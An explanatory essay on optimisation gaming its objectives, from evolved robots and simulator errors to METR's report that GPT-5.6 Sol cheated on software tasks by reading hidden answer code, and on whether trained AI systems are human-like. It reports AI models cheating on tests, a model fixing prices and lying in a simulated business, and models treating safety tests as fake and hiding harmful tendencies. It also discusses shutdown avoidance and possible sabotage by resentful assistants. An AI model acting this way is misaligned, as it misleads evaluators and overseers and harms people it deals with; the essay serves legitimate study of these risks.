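*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) attributes the gap between simulated and real performance to the approximations in every simulation. Searching for the best design in simulation tends to widen this gap. Suppose 1,000 designs would all score 10 in reality, and the simulator adds a normally distributed random error to each score, with a standard deviation of 1. The winner will typically score about 13.2 in simulation, because the search picks the design the simulator overrates most. With a million designs, the winning score rises to about 14.9 even though the designs are no better, so larger searches need more careful checks.

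Building the winning design is the most direct way to check whether it relies on an error in the simulator. Cheney's vibrating robots would have stayed in place on a real floor, which doesn't let a robot sink in and then throw it out. But building a design doesn't reveal a loophole in the score, because a real tower would also fall over and get the same average speed as a simulated one. Someone still has to watch what the design does and compare it with what the designer wanted.

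A cheaper check is to randomise the simulator, which researchers call domain randomisation. Each trial uses slightly different conditions, as when Yu and colleagues varied the friction and mass of their metamachines during training. The search then maximises

average of J(m, π, s) over many versions s of the simulator

instead of the score in a single version. Suppose an ordinary walker scores 6 in each of ten versions, while a design that relies on an error scores 20 in the original version and zero in the other nine. The second design wins in the original simulator, but its average is only 2.

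This works only if the researchers vary whatever the design depends on. Changing friction and mass might not have affected Cheney's vibrating robots, since they depended on the length of the time step, which isn't a physical property. Feldt's overflow would also have remained in any version that stored numbers the same way. Other remedies for the reality gap include correcting the simulator with measurements from real robots, and training on simulated and real data together.

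### Why the stories give no rate

Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution, but these cases don't show how often exploits occur. They asked for stories on mailing lists for researchers in the field, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The stories show that exploits have occurred in many kinds of experiment, but nobody counted the uneventful runs.

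Ordinary research papers underreport unexpected behaviour because, as Lehman and colleagues point out, researchers usually fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version. To estimate how often such behaviour occurs, someone would have to choose a set of searches in advance, inspect every winner and apply the same acceptance test to each.

### An AI model that cheated on its test

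Today's AI systems also find exploits. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June on a set of software tasks and measured how much exploits affected the result. It defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids, whether or not the model intends to deceive. In one task, the model read hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

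The test produces a figure called the 50 per cent time horizon. METR rates the difficulty of each task by how long it takes a person, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In outline, the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, b sets how steeply that chance falls, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With an invented horizon of 8 hours and b equal to 1, the model would complete 80 per cent of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 32-hour ones. The horizon refers to human working time. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, it does not say how long the model can run.

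METR calculated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of what the model can do. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all data for several of the most informative long tasks.

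The results differ so much partly because the test has few long tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it solves, because without failures the estimate has no upper limit. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more, so changing a few results on the longest tasks can greatly change the estimated horizon.

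Other evidence makes the highest figure hard to believe. METR judged from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It also thinks that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

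METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should make high estimates less uncertain, but the testers still have to detect cheating and decide how to count it.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a later model appeared to misbehave much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

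Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying computer programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested every mutant in a separate environment and removed any that outpaced its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while, then began to rise again, because the programs had evolved not to copy themselves when given the test's fixed inputs. When Ofria randomised the inputs, programs evolved that copied themselves faster only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each family line in the main environment and removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors there.

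## Whether the lesson carries over to AI systems

Sims's falling towers and GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating both raised a score in a way that the people who set it did not want. That likeness invites a broader comparison. If a search for a fast robot seldom returns a human body, perhaps the training of an AI system seldom returns anything like a human mind. In steps, the argument is:

1. Optimisation does not reliably preserve human traits that the objective leaves unscored.
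2. Developers make AI systems by optimisation.
3. The objectives they use do not score human likeness.
4. So the appearance, reasoning and conduct of AI systems need not match what people expect.

Saying that AI systems "need not" be like people means only that they could be different. To conclude that they probably will be, we would also have to show that human-like systems are a small share of the good systems that training can easily reach. The argument about bodies needed the same premise.

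Premise 3 is doubtful, but the other two are safe. Premise 1 is safe as worded because "reliably" allows for traits that survive by luck, as useless bricks can in a Lego crane. Premise 2 is safe because a program makes a language model by adjusting billions of numbers in a neural network to improve a score, and nobody writes the model's rules by hand.

### Appearance, workings and conduct

The conclusion also combines three claims that need different evidence. The claim about appearance is the easiest to settle, because a language model is a file of numbers and has no appearance. The people who build a product around it decide whether customers interact with a chat window, a voice, a cartoon face or a robot. A human face on an AI product therefore reflects its designers' taste and has little to do with how the model was trained.

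Researchers have to look inside a system's network to find out whether it reasons as people do. Learning whether it also behaves as people do requires testing it in many situations, including some that its training did not cover. A chess match in the 1990s showed that neither kind of evidence can replace the other.

In 1989 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, said that no machine would ever beat him. Seven years later he played IBM's Deep Blue, and in the first game the computer gave up a pawn with no forced way of winning it back. Kasparov called this "a wonderful and extremely human move". But Deep Blue chose the move by a process unlike a human's. It searched through a vast number of continuations and rated the results with a fairly simple formula, without any learned feeling for a good position. Kasparov won that match and lost the next one, in 1997.

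Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell this story in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use it to warn against treating an AI system as a person and against expecting it to act like a stereotypical machine. Kasparov had assumed that a machine would play like a human without intuition.

### Where the idea came from

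The idea that minds could take many forms is older than Sims's creatures. In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), the British philosopher Aaron Sloman argued against drawing a single line between things that have minds and things that don't. He wanted researchers to explore a space of designs, from animals to computer programs. He later paired this "design space" with a "niche space" of possible requirements. On that view, he wrote, there is no one right architecture, and comparing designs usually reveals trade-offs rather than a single best one.

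Sloman cited the diversity of living things to show that many architectures can succeed. But in *Can we design a mind?*, Sloman (2002) opposed the view that evolved minds are a random tangle of mechanisms that happen to work, and argued that the space of designs has a structure people can understand.

Later work has widened the space of possible minds. Shanahan's *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018) includes extraterrestrial minds and kinds that could have evolved but never did. Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* (2014) treats every mind as software and proves that there are infinitely many. That result doesn't show which ones developers are likely to build, and many of those they build could still be of the same kind.

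Yudkowsky warns against generalising about all possible minds. A trillion bits could specify up to 2^1,000,000,000,000 minds, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one has some property has as many chances to be true. This counts equally against claims that every AI system must share human feelings and claims that every AI system must be alien.

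In *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, he also explains why people make the first mistake. He defines anthropomorphism as using one's own brain to predict something that works very differently. His example is a group of biologists who believed, before 1966, that predators would restrain their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. Michael Wade later created the rare laboratory conditions in which selection acts on whole groups. The adults in his populations evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. Because this evidence concerns evolved behaviour, it is more relevant to how AI systems act than the shape of a robot is.

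In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, separates intelligence from goals. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of this skill could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach. He claims only that these combinations are logically possible, not that they are likely or easy to build.

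Bostrom also claimed that an AI system with a simple goal would be easier to create than one with human-like values and dispositions. He wrote this before large language models existed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now says in *The persona selection model* that "human-like behavior appears to be the default" for AI assistants, and that it wouldn't know how to train one that wasn't human-like. The two claims are partly compatible, because a system can behave in a human-like way without having human values. But Bostrom assumed that designers would specify goals directly, whereas most developers now start by training a model on human writing.

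None of these arguments depends on evolved bodies, but bodies could still add to them. Sloman, Yudkowsky and Bostrom describe what is possible, while a body search shows where a real optimiser ended up. How much we can learn about AI from that depends on whether body searches and AI training score similar things and start from similar places.

### Human text in the objective

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, pre-training, the model reads a huge collection of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its score is

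average of log p(next token | the text so far),

where p is the probability it gave to the token that really came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the logarithm is −0.69. If it gave only 0.05, the logarithm is −3.00. Training adjusts the network to raise the average.

People wrote most of the text used in pre-training, so the pre-training objective scores likeness to human writing at every token. A robot search that worked this way would compare each body with millions of photographs of people. Premise 3 is therefore false for pre-training.

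However, two networks that assign the same probabilities get the same score, regardless of how they compute them. A network needs some method of multiplying to predict the worked solution to 347 × 28, but it need not use the one taught in school. This objection therefore weakens the claim about inner workings less than it weakens the claim about conduct.

*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* by Yudkowsky and Soares describes an excellent actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar. She could do this sober, because predicting many individuals takes different machinery from being one of them. This is a good reply to the claim that a model trained on human text must work like a human internally. It is a weaker reply to the claim that the model will behave like a human, because an actress who stays in character all day behaves like her character.

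Later stages, called post-training, turn the text predictor into an assistant. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning that rewards answers people liked or answers that solved a mathematical problem. A correct solution can receive the full reward whether or not a person would have written it that way, so premise 3 seems much more plausible here.

But many developers add a penalty that brings human likeness back in. The objective then becomes

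reward − β × average of log(p_new / p_start),

where p_new is the probability that the trained model gives to its own output, p_start is the probability that the model gave to the same output before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer has become ten times as likely as it was, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 of its reward. The starting model writes like the people it learned from, so a penalty for moving away from it indirectly rewards writing like them. Some developers use a very small β or leave the penalty out.

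### Conduct learned from characters

If human text is the source of human-like conduct, changing the text should change the conduct. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites a direct test. Tice and colleagues found that adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to a model's pre-training text made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding more descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. This resembles changing a robot's encoding while keeping its task the same.

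Marks and colleagues at Anthropic use such results to support a broader account. They argue that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional machines, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In their account, rewarding an answer makes the model more like the sort of character who would give it.

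The account explains an otherwise puzzling result from 2025. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and the model then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world in unrelated conversations. When researchers kept the same code but changed the requests to ask for insecure code, this wider effect disappeared, so the difference must come from what the requests implied. A programmer who secretly plants security holes is probably malicious, but one who writes them on request may just be following instructions.

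Other researchers found part of the mechanism in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They identified a pattern of activity inside the model and found that turning it up strengthened the bad behaviour, while turning it down weakened the behaviour. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. The training seems to have brought out a type of character that the model could already represent.

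Some of the other evidence is anecdotal. Claude, explaining why humans crave sugar, referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model that ran a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Training seems unlikely to have rewarded such statements. But a model could repeat such phrases because they are common in text, without simulating a whole character, so these cases support the account less than the experiments do.

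Assistants also do things that no ordinary person would. Some that can do advanced mathematics have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to a model simulating a human-like character badly, just as an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water will have a character give the wrong figure.

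That explanation is reasonable for a miscounted letter, but it makes the account hard to refute, because human-like behavior counts as evidence for it and any other behavior counts as a failed attempt to act like a human. Researchers could guard against this by writing down in advance how a human-like character would answer new questions, then checking how often the model gives those answers.

### A workspace inside the model

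Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for human-like organisation inside the network. They started from global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes in the brain run in parallel without our awareness, and that a thought becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read. The workspace holds only a little at a time, and people can report its contents, keep them in mind and reason with them.

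A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each token it keeps a long list of numbers, which every layer reads and updates. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know which words a list in the middle of the stack made the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. They measured how a small change to the list affected the final layer, and averaged this effect over a thousand texts. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, then gives

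lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h)).

Here h is the list of numbers, J is the table of average effects, norm rescales the result, W converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The most probable tokens form a short list of words the model is ready to use. The averaging matters because it picks out words the model could produce in general, not only those it is about to produce.

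In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply". The model output only the count. In the middle layers, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which tracked the model's progress, and "thoughts" and "consciousness", which matched the instruction to introspect.

Gurnee and colleagues chose these representations only because the model could put them into words, but the representations also had the other properties the researchers were looking for. Instructions could change them, the model used them in reasoning and in many tasks, and they made up a small part of its total activity. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

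The model's workspace and the brain's do similar things through different mechanisms. The brain's workspace is thought to depend on signals that loop back, while information in the model passes through the layers once for each token. The model also has no obviously separate input processors. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether representations compete to enter the model's workspace in the sudden, all-or-nothing way the theory describes in the brain.

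Human text may not be the cause of the likeness either. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a workspace is useful because one part of the network can write a result once and many others can read it. If that is the reason, the model and the brain converged on it, as separate robot searches sometimes converge on four legs. To test this, researchers could train the same type of network on game records or protein sequences instead of human text and look for a similar structure. They would need to adapt the lens, since it identifies representations by the words they lead to.

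Anthropic was studying its own models, which is a reason for caution, but it did ask for outside views. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic, names Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace model of the brain. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say they exchanged several rounds of questions with a member of the team while the report was still changing, partly in response to these exchanges.

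Models can also resemble one another without resembling people. Huh and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as vision models and language models improve, their representations of which things are similar increasingly match. The overlap the researchers measured was still low. Shared training material could produce this overlap, and so could the structure of the world, which people also have to represent.

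### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning can produce great skill without human examples. Marks and colleagues cite the programs that learned chess, shogi and Go from randomly initialized networks and reached superhuman strength. Anything those programs learned about planning cannot have come from human characters. It is still unclear what happens when reinforcement learning starts with a model already trained on human text.

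DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published one of the clearest cases in January 2025. It took a pre-trained model and trained it on problems with checkable answers, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, became much better at mathematics, but its written reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. The reward was only for correct answers, so the model had no incentive to make its reasoning readable. For the next version, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to follow but slightly lowered performance.

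R1-Zero's reasoning still contained human habits. At one point the model interrupted itself with "Wait, wait", as a person might after noticing a mistake. Later in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes used ordinary words such as "vantage" and "watchers" in its reasoning in ways that were hard to interpret. Both models took their vocabulary from people, and training had begun to change how they used it.

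Post-training can also alter a model's behaviour outside the conversations it covers. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, a user's message set two tasks and said that a coin flip would decide between them. Heads meant a probability problem, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over 50 variants of the test, it consistently favoured the task that it tended to prefer as an assistant. A pure predictor of human text should not favour either side, and the pre-trained model that Sonnet 4.5 came from usually gave each about 50 per cent.

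The more a model learns in post-training, the less its pre-training on human text should explain its behavior, and the further the lesson should carry over. One view is that post-training mainly draws out abilities the model already has from pre-training. In support of this, Guo and colleagues found in 2025 that models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes. But Donoway and colleagues found the same year that small pre-trained models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

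Marks and colleagues report an intuitive impression that their account did not become a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training. They also warn that researchers may find it easier to interpret representations left over from pre-training than ones that reinforcement learning created. If so, current tools would make models look more human than they are. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating does not settle how human models are, because people also cheat on tests.

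### Two thought experiments

Suppose a company trains a language model from random weights, using only rewards for completed tasks. The only human sentences in its training are the problem statements.

A random network would most likely learn nothing. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it has about one chance in 10^50 of producing a particular ten-token answer, so it would almost never receive a first reward. Chess programs can learn from random play because even two random players sometimes reach checkmate. Training the network would require first tasks that random answers sometimes solve, or rewards for partial progress.

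If it succeeded, the argument from bodies would apply with few changes. The model would have no characters to imitate and no reason to use words as people do unless its tasks required it. A task such as persuading a customer would force it to learn human language, much as moving a box led robots to evolve arms. If the model developed a workspace anyway, that would be strong evidence that hard problems call for one.

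Suppose a search for a fast robot starts with a human body. It selects only for speed, and mutations can change any part of the body.

Early results would probably look like a runner with longer, thinner legs and lighter arms. Whether the search ever leaves the human layout depends on whether it can get past worse designs along the way. Suppose the human body scores 10, a good four-legged body scores 14, and a body halfway between them scores 7 because its arms are too long to swing and too short to reach the ground. A search that accepts only small improvements never gets past the halfway body, so it keeps two legs even though the objective doesn't require them. A search that can make large changes, or that tolerates weak designs for a while, may reach four legs.

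The second search also predicts which human traits would change first. A heavy head slows the body, so it should shrink. The number of toes may hardly matter, so it could stay at ten or drift. Other parts should remain because much else has come to depend on them. Marks and colleagues point to vertebrate forelimbs, which share one arrangement of bones even though animals use them for different purposes. Evolution adapted an existing limb, and Marks and colleagues expect deep learning to reuse a model's simulated characters in the same way.

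Today's language models are much closer to the second case, while most of the body searches in earlier sections are closer to the first because they started from random designs. This difference is the main reason to doubt that the results of those searches carry over to language models. A random start gives human traits no advantage, but pre-training gives them a very large one. The penalty for moving away from the starting model increases that advantage, just as a body search would favor human shapes more if it subtracted points for each difference from a human body.

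The second case still allows for change. DeepSeek's result fits this case well, because readable reasoning slightly reduced performance and declined when nothing rewarded it. Politeness in the final answer usually has little effect on performance, and many developers reward it, so it should last longer. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The persona selection model* describes a similar forecast, in which more reinforcement learning distorts the existing character instead of replacing it. Marks and colleagues think models may become less human-like if developers train them for work far from any human role, such as reading industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories directly.

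### From a strange form to hostile goals

Evolved robots are poor evidence for the further assumption some people make that a strange system will have strange or hostile aims. The metamachines and the ST5 antenna had unfamiliar forms but familiar objectives. The metamachines' task was to walk, and the antenna's was to send and receive radio signals.

Bostrom's thesis doesn't support the step either. If almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, we can infer little from a system's intelligence about whether its goals are hostile. His case for danger rests on a separate thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that certain intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. A system whose goal is to count sand can count more of it if it stays on, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. The same reasoning would apply to a system that looked and sounded completely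 human.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect advanced AI to be extremely dangerous. They fear a disaster in which a system that is indifferent to people harms them while pursuing something else, and they reject the idea that it will hate people.

*The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper, suggests that people expect any superior mind to want to dominate because natural selection, the only natural process they know of that produces complex minds, is ruthlessly competitive. In a shorter version of the argument, this is called projecting "our own Darwinian demons" onto AI. Reinforcement learning on mathematical problems involves no struggle to survive and reproduce, which removes one source of aggression. It doesn't remove the instrumental reasons for aggression that Bostrom describes, and a model can also learn aggression from stories that depict it.

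The mistake is easier to make because many people who write about AI picture a language model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. A reader who replied to *What is the best argument that LLMs are shoggoths?* objected that this picture combines several claims, some of them doubtful, including that the model has true goals and that these are horrific. It is better to check the claims one at a time.

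Marks and colleagues ran one such check by giving Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that usually marks a conversation. If a monster with its own goals sat behind the Assistant, it might show itself when the model was not playing the Assistant. Instead, the model continued the request as if it were part of a data file, much as a pre-trained model would. They see this as evidence against the strongest versions of the shoggoth view, though the coin-flip result shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect other text. Neither test could rule out a goal that appears only in rare situations.

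### From a human manner to human motives

The opposite mistake is to trust a system because it talks like a person. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to run a simulated business for maximum profit, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. A person who did this might be greedy or afraid of losing a job. The model's instruction to make money and its training on a lot of text about how people do so are enough to explain its conduct without either motive.

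A humanlike manner can also hide a model's internal processing. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in a model's workspace during safety tests, a sign that the model represented the scenario as a test. When they removed those representations, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies that had not appeared in its earlier, polite answers.

Marks and colleagues describe how a system could be human-like at every moment and still pursue a goal that none of its human-like characters has. If a company trained an assistant to keep users talking, the model might learn to switch between characters, using whichever one held the user's attention. Each character could be sincere and friendly without aiming to keep the user online, because that aim would belong to the mechanism that switches between them.

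It can be useful to reason about an assistant as if it had human motives. Yudkowsky and Soares call it anthropomorphic to claim that AI systems will resent unpaid work and turn on humanity, because nobody can assume that a machine has the feelings behind human resentment. But Marks and colleagues take the possibility seriously. Human writing is full of people who resent forced labour, so a model that simulates a human-like assistant might simulate a resentful one. It could then sabotage its developer's work, and the damage would be the same whether or not the model felt anything.

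Yudkowsky and Soares object to assuming such feelings "without further argument", but training on human text provides one. It makes resentful conduct possible, though how likely that conduct is remains an empirical question. Researchers could follow Tice and colleagues and train otherwise identical models on text with more or fewer stories of mistreated workers who take revenge, then give the finished assistants long, thankless tasks and a chance to sabotage the work.
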